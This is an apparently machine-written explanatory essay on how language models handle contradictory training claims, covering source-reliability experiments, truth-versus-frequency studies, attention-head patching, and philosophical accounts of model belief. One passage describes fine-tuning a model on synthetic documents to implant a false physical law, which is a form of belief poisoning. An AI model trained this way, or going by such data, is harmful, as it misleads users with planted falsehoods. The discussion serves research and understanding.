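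Afterwards they compared the probabilities the model gave to two short statements, such as "Ada Marsh was born at York" and "Ada Marsh was born at Leeds". If *s*ₐ agrees with the first style's biographies and *s*ᵦ with the second's, the preference score is the share of *N* pairs in which the first statement gets the higher probability:

Pr(A, B) = (number of pairs with P(*s*ₐ) > P(*s*ᵦ)) / *N*

Both claims occur equally often, so a model that only matched frequencies should score around 50%. The newspaper's version won 63.9% of comparisons with the novel's and 60.7% of those with social media posts. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. For birthplaces alone, newspapers beat novels 58.2% of the time. Correctly spelled biographies beat misspelled ones 59.5% of the time overall and 66.3% for birthplaces, but the score for fields of study was 48.1%, which shows no sign of the effect.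 These scores count wins, not margins, so they don't show how much probability the losing claim keeps.

The short test sentences were plain in style, which raises an obvious objection. Perhaps newspapers won because plain sentences resemble newspaper prose more than they resemble fiction. That would be the simple derivation at work, with each claim coming out best after the kind of words that introduced it in training. Li and colleagues checked by rewriting the test sentences in the manner of a novel, so that someone "was born under the bright sky of" a city. These are the scores for newspapers against novels:

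| Detail | Plain test sentence | Novel-style test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 80.1 | 57.0 |
| Birthplace | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| University | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| Field of study | 63.7 | 83.5 |
| Employer | 55.0 | 56.5 |
| Average | 63.9 | 64.8 |

The novel's claims did not gain from the change, although on the simple account they should have. The newspapers' claims stayed ahead on every detail and did slightly better on average. Li and colleagues conclude from this that the style of the test sentence has no significant effect.

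The separate rows look less clear-cut than the average. The newspapers' score fell by 23 points for birth dates and rose by 20 for fields of study, so the test sentence apparently made a large difference in those two cases. Because each detail had only one sentence in each style, it is impossible to tell whether the style or some peculiarity of the sentence was responsible.

The test is also only loosely related to the strict form of the derivation, which concerns the exact words before an answer. A sentence about the bright sky of York may have the same tone as the novels in the training data but share hardly any of their wording. Still, the result counts against the idea that a model simply answers a question with the claims from texts that sound like it.

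### Learning which sources to believe

Li and colleagues suggest that newspapers won because newspaper text in the model's original training data agreed with other texts more often than novels did. To test this, they invented two sets of newspaper names and put one of the names at the start of each biography. For some people, the two newspapers' biographies disagreed, and several unattributed biographies supported one of them. The rest had only one biography from each newspaper.

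Suppose Ada Marsh belongs to the second group, with one paper giving York and the other Leeds. When the unattributed biographies of other people had agreed equally often with both papers, the model showed almost no preference between the claims about someone like her. When they had agreed with the first paper nine times out of ten, the model preferred that paper's claims about her clearly more often. The effect also appeared when the sources differed only in whether the volume number of a fictitious newspaper was above or below 1,000.

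The preference for newspapers over novels was just as easy to change. It disappeared when the supporting biographies agreed with both styles equally often, and reversed when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten.

Frequency matching would produce the same result without anything like trust, if the relevant frequencies came from texts about other people as well as those about Ada Marsh. The test sentences, like the unattributed biographies, name no source. If those biographies agree with the first paper in 90% of cases, the best prediction for an unattributed sentence about Marsh is whatever the first paper printed about her.

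In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) separated learning how reliable a source has been from learning new claims. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. Some training texts linked an alias to a name, as in "*tag* xyz Cleopatra", where the tag was one of two random six-letter strings. Others were questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". The links marked with the first tag always matched the questions and answers, while those marked with the second never did.

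The researchers then trained the same model, a 2.8-billion-weight member of the open Pythia family, only on identifications of new aliases. In this second stage, neither tag was more useful than the other for predicting the text. Even so, the model afterwards answered questions about the new aliases better if their identifications had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. It disappeared when the researchers made both tags equally reliable in the first stage.

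One version of the experiment comes close to a conflict between claims. The reliable tag marked true identifications in 95% of cases rather than always, and the unreliable tag marked false ones equally often. A few identifications with the reliable tag therefore contradicted the questions and answers about the same alias. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model relied on these false identifications more than on true ones with the unreliable tag, so the tag's record on other aliases outweighed the direct evidence about that one.

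How this happens is less clear. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity during a question could not identify which tag had accompanied the alias, so the model probably doesn't look up the source's record when it answers. More likely, the first stage changed how strongly the model learned from each new text. But when the researchers asked for names directly, the model did better on aliases introduced with a third, new tag than on those introduced with the reliable one. This doesn't fit the idea of trust, and the researchers have no explanation for it.

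*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the main result as a kind of inference, in which a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains the other training data. But ordinary pretraining provides weaker evidence of reliability than a tag that is nearly always right. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in language models, points out that pretraining documents come without information about their sources. Models would have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style, such as those Li and colleagues varied.

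Slocum, Minder and colleagues later found less sign of such an effect in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on tens of thousands of generated documents that treated a false claim as true. Making the documents' sources look more or less credible did not strongly affect what the model learned. Unlike in the earlier experiments, however, all the new documents supported the same claim. A model may learn from a dubious source that supplies many documents and still favour a better source where the two disagree. So far the evidence for learned trust comes from small, artificial data sets, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that someone should try to reproduce it with realistic training data.

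### Does the truth have an advantage?

If two claims are equally common and come from equally good sources, the true one might still have some advantage. Models tend to give correct answers higher probability than false ones after training on equal numbers of both. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov shows that much of this apparent preference comes from how researchers measure it. The paper is a single-author preprint on small models and mostly on mathematics, but its central point is a matter of arithmetic.

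Suppose that 50 documents put Ada Marsh's birth in York and 50 others spread their errors evenly over ten different towns. A model that copies these frequencies gives York 0.5 and each of the other towns 0.05. In a comparison with any one of them York wins easily, although the model gives as much probability to falsehoods in total as to the truth. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with every false answer that his program for generating errors could have produced:

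share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(falseₙ))

A model that only copies frequencies gets a share of 50% however many forms the errors take.

His main training collections contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct solution and one false one. In one collection the errors were arbitrary, for example 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11, where the right-hand side should be 2*x* + 15. In another, the errors followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. Three measures of the same model, with 86 million weights, give very different impressions of its preference for correct solutions over arbitrary errors:

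| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparisons that the correct solution wins | 87.4% |
| Its share against the one error in the training data | 77.6% |
| Its share against all possible errors | 59.0% |

The last figure is still above 50%, and a second collection of problems gave 59.4%, so the model had a modest preference for correct solutions over arbitrary errors. The three smaller models showed no such preference on the main collection. Their shares were below 50%, though this is partly because small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred in training.

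Correct solutions had no advantage over consistently false ones in models of any size, with one exception. The models gave the correct solution a higher probability in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, and in 46.7% to 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. When he made 60% of the solutions false, the smallest model gave the false one a higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. The exception was the 86-million-weight model, which gave the correct solution a higher probability in 55.6% of pairs when the false rule altered only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov can't explain this result.

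He had originally explained the advantage of truth by compression. A model with a low cross-entropy loss also compresses its training text well, and a correct rule takes up less space than thousands of unrelated errors. If compression were the reason, truth's advantage should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. Two experiments seemed to confirm this until he applied the new measure.

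In one experiment, Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with several and chose between them at random for each problem. With two false rules instead of one, the correct solution won 79% of comparisons, up from 47%, but its share of the probability hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the other experiment, a false rule required storing between 1 and 64 constants. Across that range, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when he counted only the false answer in the training data, but fell to 51.3% when he counted every answer the rule could have given. In both experiments, the correct solution seemed to do better only because the false answers split their probability among more alternatives. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that compression explains his results.

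Whether a model could predict the error did seem to matter. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct solution had a share of about 55% to 57% when the error was arbitrary, and 43% to 45% when a single visible digit in the problem determined which error would appear. However, the two groups of models trained on different problems and may not have been equally good at arithmetic. The correct solution also still had more probability than the particular error that the digit determined.

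These results give little reason to expect a model to favour the truth about Ada Marsh. A model can work out a sum from its numbers, but it can't work out where she was born from her name. In his closest test to this case, Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that Paris, for example, always became Tokyo. After training on a mixture of true and altered paragraphs, the models gave the true version a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

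A model can still give the true answer when most documents are wrong, if their wrong answers differ. Suppose 30% of documents correctly give York and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten other towns, so each of those towns gets 7%. A model that reproduces these frequencies will answer York under greedy decoding. If all the mistaken documents give Leeds, it will answer Leeds.

### The untested link

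No published experiment seems to have planted contradictory claims about the same person and then tested many paraphrases of each question. Li and colleagues came close, but tested each detail with only one plain and one novel-style sentence. They also reported averages, which don't show how often the model's answer about a given person changed with the sentence. DYNAMICQA used the edit histories of real facts, and Pham and colleagues studied their contradictory biographies to look for competing claims inside a network.

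The closest thing to a demonstration is an example from Slocum and colleagues. They trained a model on documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, which contradicted what it had already learned. Gravity actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Which law it relied on therefore depended on the request. However, these were different tasks, so the example does not show that rewording a single question would change the answer.

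A more direct test would be to train one model on the 100 documents about Ada Marsh described above, and another on 100 documents with the same totals, 60 for Leeds and 40 for York, but with both phrases favouring Leeds by three to two. The second set would have 36 Leeds and 24 York documents with "born in", and 24 Leeds and 16 York documents with "hails from". The test would use many invented people and many paraphrases of each question. If answers changed with the wording mainly in the first model, that would show that the pairing of claims with phrases was responsible. If they changed equally often in both, that would count against the explanation based on wording frequencies. Until someone runs such a test, it remains an inference that contradictory documents cause answers to change with the wording.

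## Where in the network do the competing claims meet?

An experimenter who has a model's weights can inspect its whole computation as well as its answers. They can follow an answer as it forms, change one part of the process and see whether the answer changes. If the model contains separate signals for Leeds and York, the experimenter might find where they meet, and perhaps be able to remove one and leave the other in place.

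### How a prompt becomes a prediction

Most language models are transformers, which process a prompt in a series of steps called layers. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers. The model represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its own values to these numbers.

Each layer has attention heads (25 in GPT-2 XL), which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which then processes the information at each token separately. Given "Ada Marsh was born in", the model predicts the next word from the numbers at the last token, "in". The word "in" is not specific to Ada Marsh, so attention heads must bring over relevant information from the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at "in" into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the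 scores into probabilities.

Earlier research summarised in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) suggests that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts and attention heads extract them. The weights that store the claims about Leeds and York may therefore be some distance from where the claims compete.

### Reading and replacing signals

The logit lens is a way of reading a provisional answer before the model has finished. An investigator takes the numbers at some intermediate layer and applies the final conversion to them early:

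P(layer *l*) = softmax(*W* × *x*ₗ)

Here *x*ₗ is the list of numbers after layer *l*, and *W* is the table of weights that the model normally uses only at the end, to produce the scores. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For Ada Marsh, the lens might show "London" and "the" after layer 20, "York" with a probability of 0.8 after layer 38, and "York" at 0.55 and "Leeds" at 0.4 after the last layer. That would suggest that "Leeds" became a strong candidate only late in the network.

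However, the lens can mislead. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that a token may rank first midway through the network but not at the end, and that information the model later uses may not appear among the top tokens. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the lens also favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that it can be unreliable for some models, especially in the early layers. In the example, the Leeds signal might have been present all along in a form the lens couldn't detect.

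Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects the answer. Suppose the model completes "Ada Marsh was born in" with York, and "Ben Hale was born in" with Leeds. The experimenter records one attention head's output on the Hale prompt, then reruns the Marsh prompt with that output in place of the head's own. If the answer changes to Leeds, replacing that head's output was enough to change the model's answer about Marsh.

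This shows that the head influences the answer but not that it stores the fact, since it may only pass on information from elsewhere. A failed patch is also hard to interpret because other heads may compensate for the change. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) suspect that such compensation is why they had to alter many heads at once in one of their experiments at Anthropic.

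### Two thousand invented people

Pham and colleagues used both methods on four small models: GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 1B, OPT 2.7B and Qwen3 4B, the largest of which has 4 billion weights. The models were already pretrained, and the team trained each one further on the biographies of their 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second, conflicting biography.

The conflicts concerned universities and employers, not birthplaces. In one biography, for instance, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm, and in the other he attended the University of Ohfgrgr. The names are random letters so that the models could not have learned anything about them before. There were only 25 universities and 32 companies, and each name began with a different token, so the first token after "University of" showed which claim a model had produced.

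For comparison, the researchers trained a clean version of each model on the same 2,000 people without the 1,000 contradictory biographies. They measured the entropy of the provisional answers at each layer. Low entropy means that one token has nearly all the probability.

In GPT-2 XL, the entropy of the clean and conflicted models fell together through the middle layers and diverged only at layer 40. The clean model's entropy then continued towards 0, while the conflicted model's rose towards 1. The other three models showed a similar pattern. Pham and colleagues infer that a model forms an answer early and that the conflicting information affects it only in the last few layers.

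The final entropies are about what we would expect from the training loss. Cavalli's two biographies use the same words up to the name of the university, so the best prediction at that point is an even split between two answers, which has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. The late separation is more surprising, but it depends on the logit lens, which might have missed competition in earlier layers. A second measure, the distance between each layer's provisional answer and the final one, hardly differed between the clean and conflicted models.

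### Switching the answer

To find out which layers mattered, Pham and colleagues took the people, about half of the 1,000, for whom a conflicted model gave the second biography's claim. They tried to make the model give the first biography's claim instead by replacing the output of one layer's attention heads at the last token of the prompt.

The replacement came either from the same model's response to a prompt about someone else, whose only biography named the desired university, or from the clean model's response to the same prompt about the same person. The second method avoids any differences between two people. The researchers also used it on facts from DYNAMICQA, the dataset built from Wikidata's edit histories. The table gives the share of answers that switched, with the most effective layer in brackets. Layer numbers start at 0.

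| Model | Number of layers | Invented people, signal from another person | Invented people, signal from clean model | Real facts, signal from clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 23.5% (43) | 21.4% (44) | 14.1% (46) |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16 | 72.6% (14) | 61.9% (14) | 42.5% (14) |
| OPT 2.7B | 32 | 64.9% (28) | 66.5% (28) | 30.3% (28) |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 62.6% (33) | 58.6% (35) | 27.4% (33) |

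Patching works best in layers near the end of the network, which fits the logit lens results. But the model assembles its answer at the last token, and by the late layers the signal there may already encode only the choice to output "Ukopnwm". A successful patch there doesn't show where the two claims came from. They could have been competing earlier, at the tokens of the person's name, where the researchers didn't intervene.

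### Heads that support only one claim

Pham and colleagues got much better results by choosing individual heads. Because each part of the network adds its contribution to a running total, they could divide the final score of a token into the amounts that came from different heads. Here is an invented example with three heads:

| Head | Adds to York's score | Adds to Leeds's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
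| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

York leads by one point, which makes it about 2.7 (*e*¹) times as probable as Leeds. If an experimenter removes head A, York's total falls to 4 and Leeds wins. Removing head C lowers both scores equally, so York stays ahead of Leeds, although a third town might overtake them both.

For each person, Pham and colleagues selected the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the two answers. In one experiment they removed the heads behind the model's current answer, by setting their output to zero. In another, which uses a method called JUICE, they multiplied the output of the heads behind the rival answer by five. They also repeated the removals with only the specialised heads, like A and B in the example, after discarding those that contributed strongly to both answers. These are the percentages of answers that switched to the rival claim:

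| Model | Removing 30 heads, invented people | Removing specialised heads, invented people | Removing specialised heads, real facts | Amplifying 30 rival heads, invented people | Amplifying 30 rival heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6 | 66.9 | 41.0 | 96.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 43.2 | 84.0 | 40.9 | 91.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 47.6 | 99.4 | 51.1 | 99.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.5 | 81.7 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 48.3 |

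Amplification usually worked better than removal, partly because of the experiment's design. If researchers select heads that raise the score of Leeds and make them five times stronger, it isn't surprising that the model answers Leeds. Patching the selected heads from the clean model also switched between 68% and 98% of answers about the invented people, but this method supplies the desired answer from outside.

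Removing heads gives better evidence of conflict because it adds nothing in favour of the rival claim. In Llama, removing an average of between seven and eight specialised heads made the model switch to the other biography's claim 84% of the time. If the model had stored only its first answer, it would have had to guess once that answer was lost, and a guess among the invented universities would match the other biography only about 4% of the time. This comes close to showing intra-memory conflict in the strict sense, where one network holds two signals and an experimenter can remove one while the other still produces an answer.

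Patching often worked less well in GPT-2 XL than in the other three models. Pham and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, more than twice as many as Llama, and because the relevant signals are spread more widely among them. Thirty heads make up 2.5% of the total in GPT-2 XL and nearly 6% in Llama.

### Why real facts were harder to change

In every model, almost every method succeeded less often on the real facts. The researchers attribute this to the rival answers appearing in many places in the original training data, which makes their signals more entangled. They found averages of 5 to 11 specialised heads per real fact, compared with 7 to 14 for the invented people. According to the abstract, specialised heads are far more common in the synthetic conflicts, but the increase ranges from about 25% in GPT-2 XL to nearly 100% in OPT.

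Part of the fall may simply come from a difference in scoring. For the invented people, the researchers counted a switch if the first token was right, but for the real facts they compared the complete answers. A model that began the rival answer correctly but got the rest wrong would therefore count as a success in the first test and a failure in the second.

The researchers also created the conflicts about real facts, rather than sampling ones that had arisen naturally. They trained each model further on 2,000 passages from DYNAMICQA, half of them altered to contain a conflicting answer. The clean models did not see the altered passages, but they could have learned contradictory claims about the same subjects in their original pretraining, which makes them less clean than the models trained on invented people.

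### One mechanism or many?

A model might use the same heads to settle different conflicts, whether the question is about Niels Cavalli's university or someone else's employer. Pham and colleagues looked for a shared circuit, which is a group of components that together perform a task. They selected the heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts, then patched only those heads from the clean model.

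| Model | Shared heads | Switched, invented people | Switched, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 27 | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 14 | 33.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 24 | 51.5% | 14.2% |

These rates are well below those for heads chosen separately for each person. In Qwen3, for example, patching 30 such heads switched 92.1% of answers about the invented people. Pham and colleagues tentatively conclude that there is no universal circuit for conflicts. They suggest that separate circuits extract the competing claims, and that the prompt determines which circuit produces the stronger signal and therefore the answer.

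The evidence against a shared mechanism is not strong. Half of Qwen3's answers about the invented people switched when Pham and colleagues patched only the shared heads, and GPT-2 XL had only five such heads to patch. The researchers also searched only attention heads, because the logit lens showed that attention contributed more than MLPs from about the middle of GPT-2 XL onwards. If MLPs store the facts, the two claims may share a good deal of machinery that this study could not detect. The researchers say that a finer search might still find a shared circuit.

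### What happens when the wording changes

If the stronger signal wins, rewording the question could change the answer without any change to the stored claims. Suppose "hails from" activates head A less than "was born in" does, so the head adds 1 to York's score instead of 3. York's total is then 5, and Leeds wins with 6.

Pham and colleagues did not test whether the model's answer about a given person changes with the wording of the question. They queried the model about each person with a prompt chosen at random from a set of templates, and did not report results for the same person under different templates. They also tried two additional wordings on GPT-2 XL, which for universities contained "studied at" and "graduated from". The average gap between the probabilities of the two claims, regardless of which was more probable, was 0.36 under both wordings, compared with 0.27 for the prompts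 taken from the biographies. Because the gap ignores which claim was more probable, the two averages of 0.36 could be the same whether the model kept its answer for everyone or switched from Ukopnwm to Ohfgrgr for some people and the other way for others.

Studies of other tasks suggest that reworded prompts use partly the same circuits. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits found with different wordings of one prompt, in a task where the model must work out which person in a sentence receives something. When each circuit was limited to 500 connections, all of them shared 66. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that rate sentences on a scale. After rewording, the shared components still made up more than 45% of those in either circuit, but the specific connections between components shifted. Neither result concerns fact recall,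 but both are consistent with "born in" and "hails from" activating much of the same circuitry in different proportions.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine a changed answer most directly, in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a model to write paraphrases that preserve a question's meaning but cause other models to answer it wrongly. In three example cases, they compared a model's preference for the correct and incorrect answers layer by layer, and found that the paraphrase shifted the preference towards the incorrect answer in the late layers. They treat this as a diagnosis, not as proof of the cause. The wrong answers may not have come from training documents that contradicted the right ones, so the examples could show failed retrieval or a guess instead of a conflict.

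An experiment could test this question directly by combining these approaches. Researchers would train a model on contradictory claims about people, find the people about whom it gives different answers to two wordings of a question, and ask both wordings again with the heads specialised for one claim removed. If the answers then agreed, competition between the claims would be a likely cause of the earlier difference.

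### Recalling a fact and checking it

A model can also give contradictory answers because it uses different means to recall facts and to check them. The best-known evidence comes from Kamath and colleagues, who told Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no and then asked, "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answered yes, and it answered no when they replaced "yellow" with "red."

The researchers found two groups of attention heads, which they call concordance heads and discordance heads. The first respond when a stated property fits its subject, and the second when it doesn't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. To test their account of these heads, they kept the prompt about yellow bananas unchanged, weakened a signal for yellow inside the model and strengthened one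 for red. The answer changed from yes to no. Altering the output of even one of these heads could be enough to change the answer, although turning a no into a yes took a larger change than the reverse.

Some of the same heads were active when the model judged whether 18 + 5 = 23, and Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that it first worked out the sum. Their observations agree with *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of small open models that can do arithmetic but fail to detect errors in it. Kamath and colleagues conclude that computing an answer and validating one involve distinct mechanisms, but they call their account of the heads preliminary and say more work is needed to learn how generally it applies.

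The news site The Decoder reported in *AI models don't have a unified "self"* that these mechanisms "aren't connected to each other", which goes further than Anthropic's own account. The experiments traced how the model judged a statement, but not how it recalls the colour of a banana when asked, so they could not establish that the two processes have nothing in common.

A model might therefore answer "York" when asked where Ada Marsh was born, but "no" when asked whether she was born in York, even if every training document gave York as her birthplace. Such a contradiction between two tasks wouldn't explain the different answers to the original questions about her, since both require the model to recall a place.

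## Does the model believe either claim?

Suppose the network contains two signals about Ada Marsh, so that "born in" prompts the answer Leeds and "hails from" prompts York. Whether the model believes either claim depends partly on what belief is. Philosophers disagree about that, and three of their accounts lead to different conclusions about this model.

### Three accounts of belief

On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act and speak as if it were true. Someone who believes that Ada Marsh was born in York will answer York when asked, look for her birth certificate there, and be surprised to see a plaque marking her birthplace in Leeds. The model has a few such dispositions for each city. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people often have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief, and calls this in-between believing. A man who is slowly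 forgetting a former colleague's surname may recall it in the office but not at a party. On this view, whether the model believes Marsh was born in York has no yes-or-no answer, and the best description of the model is its pattern of dispositions. Wider testing could change the verdict. If the model gave York across a hundred other wordings and tasks, and Leeds only after "born in", it would count as believing York, with one odd exception.

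On a representational account, a model believes a claim if it has an internal state that has the claim as its content and functions as a belief, for example by supplying premises for reasoning. A model that is only guessing between Yorkshire cities believes neither claim. A model with two signals has two internal states, either of which might be a belief. Pham and colleagues showed that such signals can determine an answer, but completing a sentence about someone's university is a narrow task. If the York signal also guided the model's reasoning about where Marsh went to school, the case for a belief would be much stronger. If the Leeds signal did the same under other wordings, the model might have two contradictory beliefs.

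An interpretationist attributes whatever beliefs and desires best explain a system's behaviour, without requiring any particular state inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a system's desires on this view as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as what must be true for its actions to promote those goals. Attributing a belief in York correctly predicts only one of the model's two answers about Marsh. A rule that pairs each phrase with a city predicts both, so an interpretationist has no reason yet to attribute either belief. That would change if one attribution also predicted the model's behaviour in many other tasks.

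### Can a language model believe anything?

These verdicts assume that a language model can have beliefs. To examine whether it can, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A separate classifier could read the state of each square from the model's internal numbers with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered those numbers to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit it. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. Roughly, an internal state must carry information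 about the world, affect behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. A language model produces only text, and it isn't obvious that this text is stable enough to count as pursuing a goal. Models' behaviour in games suggests that it sometimes is, but Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive. Their case therefore supports attributing something a little short of belief to models in general, and leaves open whether a particular model represents a particular woman's birthplace.

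### The argument from inconsistency

A sceptic could accept that models have some beliefs and still deny that this one has any belief about where Marsh was born:

1. To believe something about a matter, one must give stable answers to equivalent questions about it.
2. The model doesn't give stable answers to equivalent questions about Marsh's birthplace.
3. So the model has no belief about her birthplace.

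The conclusion follows from the premises, but varying answers are not enough to make premise 2 true, because sampling alone can produce them. If a model gave York a probability of 0.6 and Leeds 0.4 under every wording, we might describe it as having a steady credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 in York. Premise 2 is true of the model in our example because the probabilities it gives the answers change with the wording.

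Premise 1 would rule out too many human beliefs. Someone who has just moved house may write her old address on a form and give her new one to a taxi driver, but nobody would conclude that she has no belief about where she lives. A patient may accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate but refuse the same operation when told it has a 10% death rate. Smolin and Wilder point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) that the contradictions other researchers have found in language models also occur in people.

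When someone points out the mistake, though, the woman with two addresses will correct the form, and she will make the same correction every time. Leeds would look like a similar slip if the model always settled on York after seeing its two answers together, but not if it settled on whichever city the latest wording favoured. People may also answer two questions differently because they don't realise that the questions mean the same thing. An experimenter can check for this by asking the model whether they do.

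The premise is more plausible if it requires only *enough* stability. No particular percentage marks the boundary, and the pattern of the exceptions matters as well as their number. Suppose a model answers York under 90 of 100 wordings, and the ten exceptions have nothing in common. "It believes York" correctly predicts 90 answers, and no simple rule about wording does better. Suppose a second model answers Leeds to the 50 wordings that contain "born" and York to the other 50. "It believes York" correctly predicts only 50 of its answers, while the rule about "born" predicts all 100. An interpretationist could reasonably attribute a belief in York to the first model but not to the second. A dispositionalist can treat cases between these two as in-between belief.

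Even where the argument works, it shows only that the model that follows the rule has no settled belief about which city Marsh was born in. That model may still answer yes when asked whether she was born in Yorkshire, however the question is worded, so it could have a settled belief about the county.

### One fact or all of them?

A person who is confused about where someone was born still has beliefs about other things, and the same could be true of a model. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models for a more general kind of coherence. The models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. In each setting, they asked the models for three probability judgments and 13 decisions on each of 500 cases.

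They then inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1 from some of a model's responses to a case, and used it to predict the others. They assumed that the chance of choosing an action rises with *z*:

log odds of acting = α + β × (log odds of *z*), where β is positive

If one number predicts many different responses in this way, we can usefully treat it as a degree of belief. In the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they ranked responses correctly. Weaker models scored much lower and were more sensitive to how a decision was presented. For example, a bet that wins two points if a patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness exceeds one third. Telling a model to act when that probability exceeds one third sets the same threshold, but weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept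 the bet.

In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as a text grew longer. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics helped.

Smolin and Wilder put the relevant information in the prompt, so their results don't concern facts stored in the weights. An investigator could still apply their method to Marsh by inferring *z* from the model's responses to prompts that contain "born in", then using *z* to predict its responses to prompts that contain "hails from". The conflicted model should fail this test, even if it passes for thousands of other people.

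### When is a contradiction a fault?

Coherence norms are standards of rationality that require beliefs to fit together. A person with contradictory beliefs violates them, but they don't apply to a toaster. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) conclude that whether these norms apply to a language model depends on how it was trained.

Their argument starts from the idea that belief aims at truth. If Marsh was born in York, a novelist who imagines that she was born in Leeds makes no mistake, but someone who believes it does. The internal states of a model fresh from pretraining aim instead to predict text. If the text is contradictory, good predictions will be too, as with the perfect predictor described earlier. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally have no beliefs, and that coherence norms don't apply to them.

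They argue that post-training can change this if it rewards truthful answers and so gives the internal states the function of being true. A coherence norm then applies, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. They acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not connect the model closely enough to the truth itself. Training models to do well on the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise would also reward lucky guesses.

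If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a pretrained model and its fine-tuned successor could give the same two answers about Marsh, and only the successor would be at fault. A sceptic who calls the model irrational for holding contradictory beliefs also can't use the same contradiction to show that it has no beliefs.

For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to calculate credence. An investigator asks "Is it the case that *p*?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and all the ways of disagreeing:

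credence in *p* = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Suppose that when asked whether Marsh was born in York, the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "yes", 0.30 to "no", and the rest to evasive replies. Leaving those out, its credence in York is 0.45/0.75, or 0.60. If the same calculation gives 0.57 for Leeds, the two credences add up to 1.17, although she can't have been born in both cities. Someone who treated these credences as fair prices would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if she was born in York, and 57p for a similar ticket on Leeds. At most one ticket can pay out, so the buyer loses at least 17p.

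Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to 15 models' forecasts about shares. For one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, the average profit available from inconsistent forecasts was about 0.2% of the money staked, so its forecasts were only slightly incoherent.

Conflicting facts cause a problem for this definition of credence. The definition should give one number for each proposition, but "Ada Marsh was born in York" and "Ada Marsh hails from York" express the same proposition and might get different numbers. It also relies on yes-or-no judgments. Kamath and colleagues' experiments suggest that models may make these judgments through a different process from recall, so the judgments may not match the models' direct answers.

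### Looking for belief inside the network

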